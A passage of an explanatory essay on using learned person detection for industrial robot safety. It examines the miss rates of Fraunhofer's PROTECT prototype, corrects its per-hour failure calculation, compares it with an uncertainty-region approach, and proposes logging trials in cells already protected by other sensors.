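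PROTECT, the Fraunhofer prototype, combines a learned detector with conventional motion detection. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl et al., 2026) describes the laboratory version, in which both methods use images from three RGB-D ceiling cameras that view a robot arm from different angles. The motion detector needs no training photographs, which removes one shared cause of failure, and the three viewpoints reduce the effect of occlusion. But both methods will miss a person who is hidden from all three cameras, or who is in the dark if the images are too poor.

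On a deliberately difficult test set, the learned detector missed 1,897 of 7,532 labelled people, or about 25%. The set included hidden and fully covered people, so the rate in ordinary work should be much lower. Kurzidem and colleagues do not report how many of the 1,897 the motion detector found, so it is unclear how much combining the two detectors helps.

They propose to meet performance level b, which allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, by combining nine consecutive images. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing someone in all nine would be

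$$0.2518^9 \approx 0.000004,$$

which is below 1 in 100,000. They say themselves that this works only if there are no systematic errors, and their own examples include someone bending down to tie a shoe, who looks almost the same in all nine images.

The calculation also wrongly compares a probability per nine images with a limit per hour. At 30 images per second, an hour contains 12,000 groups of nine. Even if misses were independent, the system would miss someone for nine images in a row about once every 20 hours that a person spent in view. Not every such miss would be dangerous, but the system would need many more than nine images to meet the hourly limit, and a worker keeps walking while the software collects them.

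*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) calculates a region that should contain each human joint with a chosen probability, rather than a single position, and a safety controller keeps the robot clear of the whole region. Another check looks for inputs unlike those the networks learned from. This approach handles inaccurate positions much better than a fixed margin does. It may not help with the worker behind the pallet, because an image of stacked boxes may look normal and there is no visible person to draw a region around.

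These systems make a good case for adding learned detection to the separate sensor, and perhaps for giving it a larger role where a collision could cause only minor injury. They do not yet justify removing the separate sensor from a cell with a fast or heavy arm. The developers' descriptions are mostly consistent with this. Fraunhofer IKS presents PROTECT as surpassing light barriers, but the institute's *Safety Net* describes the demonstration as an assistance system used in addition to them.

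Bermuth and colleagues suggest collecting the missing evidence by running the learned system in real cells where other sensors already protect the workers. Each time the scanner detects someone, the software could record whether the judge and the human detector did too. Two cells with 60 visits each per day would produce 30,000 encounters in a year of 250 working days, with real workers and a realistic mix of poses, although repeat visits by the same people would count for less. The log would omit anyone the scanner missed, so reviewers would also have to watch a random sample of video from a camera that none of the layers uses.
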